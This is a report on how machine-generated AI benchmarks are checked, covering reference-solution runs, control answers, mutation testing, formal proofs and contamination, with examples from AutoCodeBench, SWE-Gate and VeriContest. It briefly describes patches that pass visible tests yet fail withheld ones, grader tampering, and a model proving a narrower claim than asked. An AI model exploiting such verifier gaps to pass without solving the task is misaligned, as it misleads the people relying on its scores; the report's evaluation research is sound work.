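# Checking machine-generated AI benchmarks: execution, sandboxing, filtering, expert review and contamination

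## What is a machine-generated benchmark, and how can it go wrong?

A benchmark is a collection of tasks for comparing AI systems, together with a rule for grading the answers. An item is a task plus everything needed to grade an answer to it, and a system's score is usually the share of items it passes. Many researchers still write items by hand or borrow them from human exams, but writing them by hand is slow and expensive, and models improve so fast that a benchmark that distinguishes between them one year may not do so the next. Benchmark builders therefore now use machines for much of the work. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences and found that 31.2% used language models to generate at least some of their items. The review covers papers only through 2024, so the share is probably higher now.

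According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, the company uses benchmark results in deployment and safety decisions, including those under its Preparedness Framework, the policy by which it tracks dangerous capabilities and decides on safeguards. If a score is too high, a company may trust a model with work it cannot do. It may also release a model without the safeguards it needs if the model's score on a test of some hazardous skill is too low.

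### The parts of an item

An item has an instruction that the model sees, a reference solution (the answer or program that the builders treat as correct), a verifier program that checks whether an answer passes, and an environment where the work and grading take place. In software benchmarks, the verifier is mostly a set of tests, which are small programs that call the submitted code and check what it does.

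*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) describes a large item of this sort from SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark of long software-engineering tasks. The instruction consists of a problem statement, a list of requirements and a description of any new interfaces. The environment is a container image, a packaged snapshot of an operating system with its libraries and files, which holds a code repository as it stood before some change. The reference solution is the patch (a file of code edits) that made the change. The hidden tests come in two lists, those that must go from failing to passing and those that must keep passing. Items can be much smaller. In *DevBench* (2026), a benchmark of code completion, the model gets the code before and after a gap, and the builders keep back the missing piece and a few assertions that check it. A logic puzzle needs hardly any environment.

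In all of these, the model works from the instruction and the verifier grades the result, but the format does not ensure that the instruction and the verifier match.

### Three ways of making items by machine

*Can Large Language Models Derive New Knowledge?* (2026) sorts automated benchmark construction by whether templates, language models or web agents produce the benchmark. The categories here are nearly the same, but the first includes any program that samples problems, and the third includes any agent that mines existing material.

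A generator is a program that produces new items from parameters and a random seed. *REASONING GYM* (Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues, 2025) presents a library of more than 100 generators, each with its own verifier. One produces puzzles about an island of sages, who always tell the truth, and fools, who always lie. In a sample item, Zoey says Riley is a fool, and Riley says at least one of the two is a sage. If Zoey were a sage, Riley would be a fool who had told the truth, which is impossible. So Zoey is a fool and Riley is a sage. The generator stores that answer with the puzzle, so no person has to work it out. A new seed gives another puzzle, and increasing the number of islanders or the complexity of their remarks makes the puzzles harder.

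A language model can also write the whole item. In *AutoCodeBench*, Chou, Liu and colleagues (2025) start from a snippet of real code and have a model rewrite it as a self-contained program, which becomes the reference solution. The model also writes a few simple test inputs to show in the problem text and at least seven others, including edge cases, to keep hidden. The builders get the expected outputs by running the program on these inputs in a sandbox (an isolated environment for compiling and running code), and the model combines the inputs and outputs into tests. The model writes the problem text last, based on the solution and tests.

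Finally, agents can search code repositories for past changes and turn them into tasks. *BenchMeUp* (Bouzenia and Pradel, 2026) starts with a plain-language specification, such as a request for real bugs from popular Java projects. A language model turns the specification into search rules, so "popular" becomes at least 100 stars on the code-hosting site GitHub. In the project 52North/sos, one search agent found a commit (a recorded change) described in its message as a fix for an identifier that grew too long. A construction agent then split the commit into two parts, one with the new test and the other with the repair. Applying the first part to the old code gives a broken program and a test that exposes the bug, and the repair is the reference solution. Before accepting a task, the system checks in a fresh container that the test fails without the repair and passes with it, and that the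 grading scripts reject an empty patch.

Requests for new features need a different check. Their tests refer to code that the change adds, so the old version may not build with the new tests. *SWE-Bench++* (Wang, Ramalho and colleagues, 2025) treats that build failure as evidence that the feature was missing, whereas earlier pipelines discarded the item as an error.

The three methods have different weaknesses. A mistake in a generator can recur in every item it samples. In a model-written item, the tests check for whatever the reference solution did, including any mistakes. Mined items reflect how the original developers worked. OpenAI points out that developers write issues and tests for one another, often during long discussions, and write the tests to confirm one particular change. The problem description, merged code and tests may therefore not form a self-contained task.

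### When is an item valid?

Dan and colleagues call a task valid if "every solution that satisfies the instruction passes and every other solution fails". It is a strict definition and a convenient one, and the rest of this report uses it. Let S be the set of answers that satisfy the instruction and P the set of answers that the verifier passes. The item is valid when

S = P.

An item can grade answers wrongly in exactly two ways, and the same item can do both. A false rejection occurs when an answer is in S but not in P, so the verifier fails a correct answer. A false acceptance occurs when an answer is in P but not in S, so the verifier passes a wrong or incomplete answer.

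OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a clear case of false rejection. The task, taken from the Python code checker pylint, is to make diagrams show the types declared in a program. The developers' own fix introduced a function named `get_annotation`, and the hidden tests import that function by name, but the name does not appear in the instruction. An engineer who solves the problem correctly under another name therefore fails at the import. Tests that require details the task never stated are over-strict tests.

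As an example of false acceptance, Dan and colleagues describe an item that asks for a new cache layer, a component that stores results for reuse. The tests check only its error handling, so a submission passes even if its read function always reports failure and its write function does nothing. Tests that leave part of the requested behaviour unchecked are usually called low-coverage tests.

The environment can cause false rejections too. In another item, the container image lacked a security library, so the test run skipped the relevant test, and the verifier counted the skip as a failure whatever the patch contained.

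A harder problem is that the definition assumes the instruction determines S, the set of answers that satisfy it, and ordinary language often leaves that unclear. Reasoning Gym's sample item for shortest paths on a grid first asks for a sequence of directions and then, just above the grid, for the length of the shortest path. The stored answer is "up right right", but "3" is what the last sentence asks for. Whether rejecting "3" is an error depends on which sentence one takes as binding, and running code cannot decide that. In software tasks, the surrounding code may resolve the ambiguity. OpenAI therefore gave its reviewing agents the whole repository, so that they could distinguish ambiguities that nearby code resolves from requirements nobody could have guessed. Somebody still has to judge what a reasonable reader would infer.

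A good benchmark also needs more than validity in this sense. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, distinguish outcome validity, where a passing grade means that the task succeeded, from task validity, where a system can succeed if and only if it has the ability under test. The condition S = P is close to outcome validity but does not ensure task validity. For example, a correctly graded request to add two and two meets the condition but does not measure skill in algebra. Bean and colleagues use a still broader concept, construct validity, which is whether a score supports the claims that people base on it. A set of flawless items can lack construct validity if the items represent the ability poorly.

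### Faulty items and leaked answers

The problems described so far are construction faults, which make an item grade answers wrongly. Contamination can affect even a sound item. It occurs when information about the answer reaches the model, during training or the test itself, by a route other than the ability being tested. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) compares two students who both score 92% on an exam, one by reasoning through every question and the other with prior access to the answer key.

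A construction fault is part of the item and so is present for every model that attempts it, whereas contamination depends on the particular model as well as the item, and sometimes on the particular run. Angulo and colleagues draw a similar line between contamination and tampering with the grader. Contamination gives the model knowledge of the answer, while tampering changes how the grader treats the submission without changing that knowledge.

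A little arithmetic shows why the score cannot separate these causes. Suppose a model gives a correct answer on a share *a* of the items, the verifiers reject a share *r* of those correct answers, and they accept a share *f* of the wrong ones. The observed score is

score = a(1 − r) + (1 − a)f.

In an invented example, a = 0.80, r = 0.10 and f = 0.20 give a score of 0.72 + 0.04 = 0.76, while a = 0.70, r = 0 and f = 0.20 give 0.70 + 0.06 = 0.76. The score alone therefore doesn't determine *a*, *r* and *f*. Contamination can raise *a*, because a recalled answer is correct, and lower *r*, because a model that remembers the reference solution also remembers the arbitrary names and details that over-strict tests require.

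This has happened with an item from Django, a framework for building websites. The tests require a new parameter called `edit_only`, which the problem statement does not explicitly ask for. OpenAI found that its model GPT-5.2, in its written reasoning on this item, recalled the parameter and roughly which Django release had introduced it. A model without that memory could write a reasonable solution and fail. GPT-5.2's prior knowledge made up for the fault in the item. The score counts the result as an ordinary pass, and the model's reasoning was needed to see that the pass depended on prior knowledge.

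### From generation to audit

Builders try to remove these problems in stages. Pipelines vary, and many skip or merge stages, but a full one runs roughly as follows.

1. Generate: selection rules keep out source material that could never become an item, such as a bug fix with no accompanying test.
2. Compile and run: execution verification, which means running the reference solution against its verifier, removes items whose code does not build or whose own solution fails.
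3. Enforce limits: a runtime budget, a cap on time, memory or processors, removes items that take too long or too much memory to solve or grade.
4. Filter: this stage removes degenerate outputs, meaning items that cannot measure anything because they are trivial, unsolvable, duplicated or non-deterministic.
5. Quarantine: builders take suspect items out of the scored set but keep their records, so that a doubtful item stops counting until someone repairs or discards it.
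6. Expert review: people qualified in the subject remove items that run without trouble but have a wrong answer, an unclear instruction or an unfair test, and give the others their sign-off.
7. Release: packaging the items and running them once more as users will run them removes those that worked only on the builders' own machines.
8. Audit: a fresh examination after release removes faults that the earlier stages missed, many of which come to light only when strong models attempt the items.

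A single check sometimes both filters problems and enforces a limit. *Blackboard Intelligence Can Surpass Autoregressive on Globally Constrained Problems* (2026) describes a generator of logic-grid puzzles that passes each candidate to Z3, a program that solves systems of logical constraints. The generator rejects a puzzle if Z3 finds more than one solution (filtering) or cannot finish within its budget (a limit). For programming-contest problems, the contest may set the limits. *VeriContest* (2026) submits its reference code to the contest's online judge and requires it to pass within the judge's time and memory limits.

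The order is largely due to cost. Experts cost more than automatic checks, so builders put them near the end, where fewer broken items reach them. *DevBench* runs syntax and execution checks first, then compares items against public benchmarks to remove near-duplicates, and then has two people review each item. *TimeSage-MT* (2026), a benchmark of reasoning about time series, adds a review by a language model from a different model family between the automatic checks and the human review, then repeats the automatic checks at the end. Repeating them is sensible, since a correction to the wording or the answer can break an item that ran properly before. Experts may also have to judge whether an item can run at all. *Cookie-Bench* (2026), where models build interactive web pages, has no single reference page to run, so before admitting a request, reviewers confirm that at least one implementation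 is feasible in a browser sandbox under the runtime constraints.

Audits come last partly because they need evidence that is unavailable at earlier stages. When models are weak, they cause most of the failures themselves, so a correct answer that was wrongly rejected is hard to notice. Dan and colleagues observe that as agents improve, flawed items cause more of the remaining failures. In February 2026 OpenAI recommended that developers report results on SWE-Bench Pro, whose tasks are generated programmatically from the histories of code repositories. It then audited that benchmark too and withdrew the recommendation.

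## What does running the reference solution prove?

Checking items by running code needs no experts and little judgement. AutoCodeBench depends heavily on this method because nobody wrote or corrected its items by hand. Chou and colleagues, who work on Tencent's Hunyuan models, released the benchmark in August 2025 with 3,920 programming problems in 20 languages, roughly 200 in each.

### How AutoCodeBench builds an item

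Chou and colleagues take snippets of real code from Stack-Edu, a collection of educational code from public GitHub repositories. The snippets range from a single function to a whole file. They use DeepSeek-V3-0324, a language model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, to rewrite them. They prompt it to remove plotting, file access and unused functions, to simulate any outside system the code needs, and to make trivial code harder and sprawling code simpler. The reference solution is therefore a rewritten version of code that a person wrote, and any testing of the original doesn't carry over to it.

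The model writes the test inputs, and running the solution in the sandbox produces the expected outputs. The model then combines these inputs and outputs into assertions, which are lines of test code that fail unless the function returns the stated value. It is instructed not to invent or alter any cases when it does this. Finally, the sandbox runs the solution against the finished tests, which catches errors such as an output that the model copied incorrectly.

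Running the solution in a sandbox is more reliable than asking a model to predict what it returns. The model has to simulate the program step by step, and a single mistake, which an interpreter wouldn't make, gives a wrong expected value. Chou and colleagues note that models tend to produce incorrect outputs on difficult problems, which are the problems a benchmark of strong models needs most. For this reason, they prefer their method to that of KodCode, an earlier dataset in which a model writes the complete tests, including the expected values.

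When the model finally writes the problem text, Chou and colleagues tell it in the prompt that the code is correct. In early attempts, the model often left out something essential, such as the name of the function that the tests call, so they set six rules. The text must name the programming language, describe the task precisely, name every function and class that the tests use, define the input and output formats, include the example tests, and give no hints about the solution.

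A reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-0528, then compares the text with the tests and rejects items where the two don't match. Its checklist includes names, randomness, numerical precision and requirements missing from the text. Further filters balance the topics and discard problems that a weaker model always solves.

Only six languages go through the whole process. For the other 14, a model translates spare problems, for example from Python into Ruby or Julia.

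This procedure produces more problems than people could easily write by hand. The benchmark has 3,920 problems with 37,777 test cases, and Chou and colleagues used leftover material from the same pipeline to make another 37,000 problems for training models. They also argue that human annotators mostly know Python and algorithms, and that few could write good problems about, say, communication software in Elixir. Hand-made benchmarks that cover many programming languages therefore tend to be lopsided.

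Xie, Xie and colleagues (2024) had earlier made a similar case for scale in *CodeBenchGen*. They used GPT-4 to turn code from 367 repositories into 1,931 items. People only had to set requirements and write prompts, which takes the same amount of work however many items GPT-4 produces.

### What a passing run establishes

Let R be the reference solution and x₁, …, xₙ the test inputs. The pipeline stores yᵢ = R(xᵢ) as the expected outputs, and the verifier passes a submission A if A(xᵢ) = yᵢ for every i. So the set P of answers that pass is

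P = { A : A(xᵢ) = R(xᵢ) for i = 1, …, n }.

If the tests' expected outputs came from running the reference solution, rerunning it against those tests doesn't show that it is correct. The run can fail only if a value was miscopied, the solution behaves differently from one run to the next, or the environment has changed.

A passing run does show that the code compiles, that the sandbox has the libraries it needs, and that at least one program can pass the tests. Machine-written items often fail this check. Xie and colleagues started with 4,079 snippets, and only 1,260 became items whose solution passed its tests before any debugging.

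But the definition of P does not include the instruction, and the set S of correct answers depends entirely on it. The run therefore gives no evidence that S = P, which is the condition for a valid item. It would give some evidence if a person had worked out the expected outputs by hand from the problem text. A pass would then show that two separate derivations agree, and an error would get through only if it occurred in both. When the outputs come from R, the test compares a single derivation with itself, so any bug that affects R's output on the test inputs becomes part of the answer key.

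Agreement between the solution and the tests means even less if the builders can edit both. In CodeBenchGen, when a solution fails its tests, a model can change the solution, the surrounding code or the tests, and then run everything again. Three rounds raised the number of passing items from 1,260 to 2,343. Many of the repairs were presumably right, since a failure may well come from a bad test. But the loop ends as soon as code and tests agree, even if the model made them agree by changing a correct test to fit faulty code.

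### A missing rule for ties

Suppose the instruction for an item reads: "Write a function `top_words(words, k)` that returns a list of the k most frequent words, most frequent first." The reference solution is

```python
from collections import Counter

def top_words(words, k):
    counts = Counter(words)
    return sorted(counts, key=lambda w: (-counts[w], w))[:k]
```

The sort key puts higher counts first and breaks ties alphabetically. One of the hidden tests uses the list plum, fig, plum, pear, apple with k = 2. Plum occurs twice and the other three words once each, so those three tie for second place. The sandbox runs the reference solution and records "plum, apple", which the pipeline turns into an assertion.

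| How a submission breaks ties | Output | Satisfies the instruction | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabetically, like the reference | plum, apple | Yes | Pass |
| By first appearance | plum, fig | Yes | Fail |
| In reverse alphabetical order | plum, pear | Yes | Fail |

All three submissions are correct, but the verifier rejects two of them. One of the rejected solutions breaks ties by first appearance, as Python's `Counter.most_common` does, so the shortest natural answer to the problem fails. Raising k to 4 makes every submission return the same four words, but the lists still don't match because the three tied words come in a different order.

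Rerunning the reference solution will give "plum, apple" every time. It can't expose the fault, which is a mismatch between the instruction and the test, because the run involves only the solution and the test. To expose the mismatch, someone has to run a different correct program or notice it while reading.

AutoCodeBench's later steps might catch the problem, but parts of their design make that less likely. The prompt specifies example tests without edge cases, so a tie will probably occur only in the hidden tests, which the solver can't see. The model that writes the problem text is instructed to leave out hints and implementation details, and a tie-break inside a sort key can easily look like one. The reviewing model checks whether the tests go beyond the instruction, but its prompt exempts "reasonable edge cases", which could include a tie.

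A simple bug in the reference goes undetected in much the same way. Suppose the instruction now specifies alphabetical order for ties, but the reference stops one word early and never counts the final "apple", so the stored output becomes "plum, fig". A correct submission returns "plum, apple" and fails, while a submission with the same off-by-one error passes. The reviewing model is given the problem and the tests but not the solution, so to spot the error it would have to work out the right output itself. Models are unreliable at that, which is why the builders use a sandbox.

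Writing the instruction last gives some protection here. If the model writes in the instruction that the code skips the last word, the item is odd but valid. But the model may describe what the function's name and comments suggest, and telling it that the code is correct probably makes this mistake more likely.

### A real item with the same fault

Chou and colleagues print one of AutoCodeBench's JavaScript problems in full. The task is to write a function that converts an octal number (base 8) to binary. For the input "0000", the hidden test requires ten zeros. Treating the input as a number gives a single zero, and writing each octal digit as three binary digits gives twelve. A program returns ten zeros if it leaves the first digit unpadded and pads the other three, since 1 + 3 × 3 = 10.

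The instruction contains no such rule. It says that the output should not omit leading zeros, and gives the example that "7" should return "111" and not "111". Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 removed the leading zeros, returned a single zero and failed. Chou and colleagues call this a logic error by the model. The model did ignore the sentence about leading zeros, but a solver who followed it would still have to guess the padding scheme to get ten, so it seems fairer to blame the item.

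A second case of theirs is harder to judge. A Go programming problem shows the definition of a data type, `TreeNode`, and asks for a function that uses it. Claude Opus 4.1 wrote the function without repeating the definition, so its answer failed. The instruction is worded roughly as "the type is defined as follows", which leaves it unclear whether the submission must include the definition or can assume it.

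### Bringing in another solver

Running the reference can't expose its own assumptions, so an obvious remedy is to run a different solution too. In *AutoCode*, Zhou and colleagues have a model write programming-contest problems, each with a reference solution and a slow but simple brute-force program that tries every possibility. They check both against the test cases and use the results to filter out malformed problems. The brute-force program is unlikely to share a bug in the reference's algorithm because it doesn't use that algorithm.

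In the word-counting item, a second program that scanned the list and kept the first word with the highest count would return "plum, fig". The disagreement would give the builders a reason to reread the instruction, although they could not tell from it alone which program was wrong, and in this case neither is. The remedy works only to the extent that the two programs are independent. If one model writes both and habitually sorts ties alphabetically, the programs will agree and the comparison will not reveal the missing rule for ties.

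A person's solution is a more independent check on the reference than a second program by the same model. Xie and colleagues gave 64 of their items to computer science graduate students, who could search the web but not use AI, and found that 81.3% of the items were solvable. But the students saw the test results after submitting and could revise their answers, so they could pick up an unstated rule from a failed test. Some of the items they solved may not have been solvable from the instruction alone. Some of the items they didn't solve may also have been solvable but hard.

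### How many items were valid?

Chou and colleagues also had people check AutoCodeBench. Six professional annotators marked items as valid or invalid in the six languages that went through the full pipeline, with a model's analysis of each item to refer to. They accepted 87.6% on average, ranging from 83.5% for Python to 93.3% for Shell, the language of command-line scripts.

The most common fault was an incomplete problem description. Some tests called functions or classes that the description didn't name, and others required a specific edge-case message that it didn't include. We would expect such faults to remain after execution has removed code that doesn't run. Chou and colleagues found similar gaps in BigCodeBench, which people annotated by hand, so these faults are not unique to machine-generated benchmarks.

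The 87.6% figure covers less than it appears to. The annotators accepted tests that missed some boundary conditions, so the remaining 12.4% mostly reflects tests that contradict the instruction or go beyond it, rather than tests that let wrong answers through. The check also left out the 14 translated languages, which make up 2,787 of the 3,920 items (71%). Translation can add errors, and a rule missing from the original will usually be missing from the translation too, because the model translates the text and the tests together.

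Even so, an error rate of 12.4% is large compared with the differences between models' scores. On the leaderboard in the conference version of the paper, Claude Opus 4.1 with reasoning is first with 55.4%, GPT-5 is just under two points behind, and the top ten entries, all models from 2025, are within 7.2 points of each other. If the error rate in the six languages held for all twenty, the percentage of invalid items would be larger than the gap between first and tenth place.

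The ranking may still be right. A faulty item that every model fails lowers all the scores equally and doesn't change their order. Faulty items change the gap between two models only if one model passes more of them than the other. With 12.4% of items faulty, a difference of about 15 percentage points in the pass rate on those items would be enough to produce first place's lead over second. Producing the 7.2-point gap between first and tenth would take a difference of 58 points, which is much less plausible. So the faults could easily reorder models with neighbouring ranks, but they are unlikely to explain the gap between the top and bottom of the table.

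The effect on the absolute score is easier to see. Claude Opus 4.1 failed 1,745 items, and Chou and colleagues asked another model, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, to find the cause of each failure. It attributed 538 (31%) to a faulty problem or faulty tests. Without those items, the score rises from 55.4% to 64.3%. This isn't a corrected score, because removing only failed items is bound to raise it, and some of the items that Claude passed may be faulty too. DeepSeek also missed at least one faulty item if the octal problem counts as faulty, since it judged that problem sound.

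Chou and colleagues acknowledge that the sandbox cannot guarantee the quality of the problem text or the completeness of the tests, and they propose repeated rounds of checking by stronger models. Tencent has since released a second version, *AutoCodeBench V2* (2026), and fixed several bugs in the sandbox's parsing of programming languages. On 17 February 2026 the builders released an updated V2 dataset with several bugs fixed. All the models' scores rose, as one would expect if the benchmark had been rejecting correct answers before the update.

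## How are the tests themselves tested?

Running the reference solution tests the verifier on only one answer, and builders often base the verifier on that same answer. They can also test it on other answers whose correct grade they already know, like the controls in a laboratory experiment. The verifier must fail negative controls, such as an empty answer or a known wrong one, and pass positive controls, which are correct answers written differently from the reference.

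### Answers with a known grade

The word-counting item from the previous section, whose instruction gives no rule for ties, can serve as an example. In its hidden test, the list is "plum, fig, plum, pear, apple", and the expected answer for the two most frequent words is "plum, apple".

| Control | Output | Correct grade | Actual grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returns an empty list | (nothing) | Fail | Fail |
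| Puts the least frequent words first | apple, fig | Fail | Fail |
| Breaks ties by first appearance | plum, fig | Pass | Fail |

Both wrong answers fail, as they should. Only the correct answer with a different tie-break reveals the fault.

If an empty answer passes, the tests either never ran or check nothing that the task asks for. In *Benchmarking LLM Agents for Behaviorally Adequate Test Generation from Software Requirements*, Qi, Liu and colleagues (2026) study items where the answer is itself a test. The agent reads a scenario in plain language and writes a function to carry out each step. They point out that a scenario can pass even if every function is empty, since an empty function contains nothing that could fail. For their own reference tests, they ran each scenario with its test code removed and kept the item only if the scenario then stopped passing.

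Researchers can check tests by running them on answers already known to be right or wrong. This shows whether the tests cover too few cases, so that a wrong answer passes, or are so strict that a correct one fails. *InteractBench* (Li, Shen and colleagues, 2026) uses both kinds of answer. It has 322 contest problems in which a program must discover hidden information by sending queries to a judge program. The contest sites don't let researchers submit answers in bulk, so language models write a local copy of each judge. Before accepting a copy, the researchers run it on 15 human submissions that the official judge accepted, 15 that it rejected, and 15 more wrong programs made by slightly altering existing submissions. The copy must grade all 45 correctly. If it fails, a model gets feedback and tries again, up to three times. Human experts had to step in for the 31 problems where this was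 not enough.

### Fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass tests

For tasks that change existing code, the old code is a simple negative control. A fail-to-pass test fails on the old code and passes once the reference patch is applied, so it combines the empty-answer control with the reference run. A pass-to-pass test passes both before and after the patch and is meant to catch submissions that break something that used to work. An empty patch passes every pass-to-pass test, so each item needs at least one fail-to-pass test to distinguish a repair from an empty patch.

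A benchmark needs both fail-to-pass tests and regression tests, which check existing behaviour. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which repair agents could see the benchmark's own fail-to-pass tests. Some of the resulting patches passed those tests but failed the withheld regression tests. Results also depend on which regression tests are run. Another audit reviewed in the paper ran all the developers' available tests on 877 patches that had already passed on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 human-checked issues from Python projects, and 68 of the patches failed.

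A fail-to-pass result shows only that the test distinguishes two particular programs, the old code and the code with the reference patch. *SWEPatchTest* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from the web server Caddy, which failed to start if a global setting listed more than one network address. A test written by the model GPT-5.6-sol failed on the old code and passed with the reference patch. But it did not check the order of the addresses, so it accepted a patch that fails the official tests, which do check the order. It also required an error message when the setting was empty, although the issue does not mention one, so it rejected a patch that passes the official tests.

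Lu and colleagues ran such model-written tests on 82,579 patches by coding agents for 619 tasks. GPT-5.6-sol's tests behaved correctly on the old code and the reference patch in 59.29% of tasks. They also matched the official tests' results on every other patch in only 9.21% of tasks. This standard is strict, because the average task has about 45 correct patches and 89 wrong ones, but 9.21% was the best result among the 12 systems compared.

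### Planting bugs

A new item seldom comes with a supply of wrong answers, so builders make their own. In mutation testing, a program or a language model plants a small bug in the reference solution, for instance by changing "greater than" to "greater than or equal to", and then runs the tests on the altered program, called a mutant. If a test fails, the tests have caught the mutant. If they all pass, the mutant has survived. Some edits change nothing about what the program does. In the word-counting function, adding 1 to every frequency in the sort key leaves the order as it was. No test of behaviour could catch such an edit, so it doesn't count:

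mutation score = caught / (planted − those that change nothing)

Suppose a tool plants 40 bugs, 4 of them harmless, and the tests catch 27. The score is 27 / (40 − 4) = 27/36 = 75%. The nine real bugs the tests missed show where to add tests. Including the harmless ones in the total would give 27/40 = 67.5% and make the tests look weaker than they are.

No procedure can decide for every pair of programs whether they behave alike, so the number of mutants to subtract is partly a matter of judgement. In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) ask three language models whether each mutant behaves like the original program and take the majority answer.

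Mutation testing finds gaps that coverage can miss. Coverage is the share of the code that the tests run, but a test can run a line without checking its result. When Yu and colleagues generated extra tests for SWE-bench Verified, their first batch exposed at least one previously passing patch in 190 of the 500 items. Adding tests for code that had not yet run raised the number to 198, and adding tests aimed at surviving mutants raised it to 251.

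Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe to Generate*, planted bugs in the reference patches of the same benchmark, and in 77% of items at least one altered patch passed all the tests. One item, from Django, changes the output format of a function that escapes special characters. A second function reads that output to build links, so the developers' patch updates both functions, but their test checks only the first. A patch with a bug planted in the second function passed, and so did a coding agent's real submission that left that function unchanged.

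The 77% is probably higher than the share of items with a serious gap, because a surviving variant may differ from the reference in a way the issue doesn't specify. For 211 of the 500 items (42%), Li and colleagues produced new tests that met their own conditions.

Researchers can also use planted bugs to check tests that a model has written, which matters because many machine-made items depend on such tests. In the study by Qi and colleagues, the system with the most passing tests, OpenAI's Codex CLI running DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, wrote a test that passed on the correct code for 82.8% of items. The test also caught every mutant (a version of the code with a planted bug) that the developers' own test caught for only 33.8% of items. Accepting tests that caught at least 95% of those mutants raised this figure to 53.9%, so near misses explain less than half of the difference.

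A high mutation score can be misleading. Suppose a tool deletes the alphabetical tie-break from the word-counting function. The mutant returns "plum, fig" and fails the hidden test, which raises the score. But the instruction gives no rule for ties, so the test has rejected a correct answer.

### SWE-Gate's four programs

*SWE-Gate* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) combines several controls in a single check. The benchmark has 303 items from 75 Python projects and tests whether a repair also respects a constraint of the kind that maintainers raise in code review. In one item, a data-analysis library silently accepts a data type that it can't export. The repair should make the library raise an error, and the constraint is that the error message must name the data type. Each item has a functional test for the repair and a separate test for the constraint.

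An agent takes the constraint from a real review comment, finds a suitable place for it in another project, plants a bug there, and writes tests and two repairs. The builders then run four versions of the project.

| Program | Functional test | Constraint test | What the result rules out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Pass | Not required | A functional test that working code fails |
| Original with the planted bug | Fail | Not required | A functional test that misses the bug |
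| Non-compliant repair | Pass | Fail | A constraint that every working repair meets anyway |
| Gold repair | Pass | Pass | Two requirements that no program can meet together |

Including a non-compliant repair is unusual. In the example, the repair raises an error without naming the type. This is a realistic wrong answer, and it shows that the constraint test checks something the functional test doesn't.

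An item can produce all four expected results and still be unfair. If the constraint test checked for the exact wording of the gold repair's error message, the gold repair would pass and the non-compliant one would fail, as the table requires. But a repair that named the type in other words would fail too. The agent also writes both the tests and the repairs and revises them until the results match, so their agreement is weak evidence that the tests are fair.

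For this reason He and colleagues added two reviews. They first inspected a pilot batch by hand and listed the recurring faults, which included tests that enforce behaviour the description never states, constraints that only repeat the issue, and constraints that prescribe one implementation. A language model then used the list to reject items, and the researchers inspected every remaining item by hand.

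Four models produced 644 repairs that passed the functional tests. Of these, 221 (34%) failed the constraint test, although the models had been told the constraint. The gold repair is the only program that the constraint test must accept to pass the check, so a few of the 221 may be valid repairs that the test wrongly rejects.

In a second experiment, He and colleagues removed the constraint from the instruction but kept the constraint test, which makes an item over-strict by definition. The share of items on which GPT-5.5 passed both tests fell from 52.8% to 41.3%, while the three weaker models lost between 1.0 and 4.9 points. These figures are rough because there was only one attempt per item, but they suggest that an unstated requirement can lower a strong model's score more than a weak one's and so narrow the gap between them.

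### Proofs in place of tests

Tests check a program on only some inputs, whereas a proof can cover every permitted input. *VeriContest* contains 1,006 contest problems, each with a Rust program, a formal specification, and a proof that the program meets the specification. The specification defines which inputs are allowed and what must be true of the output. The tool Verus checks each proof, using a setting that forbids assuming what should be proved.

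The specification now serves as the verifier, so P becomes the set of programs that satisfy it. The builders want it to accept every correct program, which would prevent false rejections, and no incorrect ones, which would prevent false acceptances. Both conditions hold when S, the set of correct programs, equals P.

First, the contest's online judge, which had no part in building the item, accepts the program. This is good evidence that the program is correct. The proof then shows that the program meets the specification, so the specification allows at least one correct program. But the specification may still be too weak. If it required only that the output contain two numbers, the proof would still succeed, and so would proofs for countless wrong programs.

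To find weak specifications, the builders pair valid inputs with wrong outputs, which they get by adding bugs to the program or altering its output directly. The typical problem has about 2,600 such pairs. A tool turns the part of the specification about outputs into a runnable program and checks whether that program rejects the wrong outputs. In one problem, the task is to find the first and last positions of a number in a sorted list, or return −1 twice if the number is absent. The specification accepted −9 and −8 as positions.

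The tool could handle 854 of the 1,006 specifications and found that 60 of them were too weak. Reviewers read the other 152 and found 13 more. With the errors that other reviews caught, 132 specifications (13.1%) needed correction. Experts had been checking specifications by eye throughout, so the 60 that the tool found suggest that careful readers can miss weak specifications.

The opposite fault, a specification that is too strict, is harder to rule out this way because the proof concerns a single program. If a problem allows several correct outputs but the specification accepts only the one this program happens to return, the proof still succeeds. *VeriContest* relies on human reviewers to notice such needless restrictions.

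### Twelve defective packages that verified

Zhai, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *From Verification Failures to Reusable Guidance for Coding Agents*, tested whether a proof can succeed despite a defect. For each of 12 Python tasks, they prepared one clean package and one with a planted defect. Each package contained a program, a formal description of how the language works, a specification and a proof. All 24 packages verified, including the 12 defective ones.

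The proof checker had made no mistake. Each claim did follow from the rules and assumptions in its package, but in the defective ones the claim was not what the task needed. The defects were of four kinds, with three packages for each:

- The specification promised too little about the result.
- The proof was about a program that differed from the source code.
- The rules for the language were wrong. An unplanted example comes from an early version of the researchers' own rules, which gave 1 as the remainder of 7 divided by −3, where Python gives −2.
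- A helper rule asserted something that nobody had proved.

In one package, a rule skipped the faulty body of a function altogether and supplied the result that the specification called for.

The researchers then had GPT-5.6 Sol audit each package without saying which ones were defective. It found 10 of the 12 defects and accepted all 12 clean packages. The audits of the other two defective packages ended in service errors without a report, and a single retry of each found the defect. The sample is too small to show how reliable such auditors are, especially as the researchers chose the tasks and planted the defects themselves. The result about proofs doesn't depend on sample size, since one defective package that verifies is enough to establish it.

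Agents also make such mistakes without being told to. In another experiment, Zhai and colleagues asked GPT-5.6 Luna to specify and prove the behaviour of a small loop, under three sets of instructions. In two of the three attempts, it proved a claim that covered only inputs of zero or below. Both proofs were valid, so rejecting them required a separate check on input coverage.

### Why over-strict tests are harder to find

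Planted wrong answers can show that a verifier accepts incorrect solutions, but they can't show whether it rejects correct ones. For example, a verifier that fails any submission whose text differs from the reference solution will pass the reference, fail an empty answer, and catch every planted bug, but it will also fail every other correct solution.

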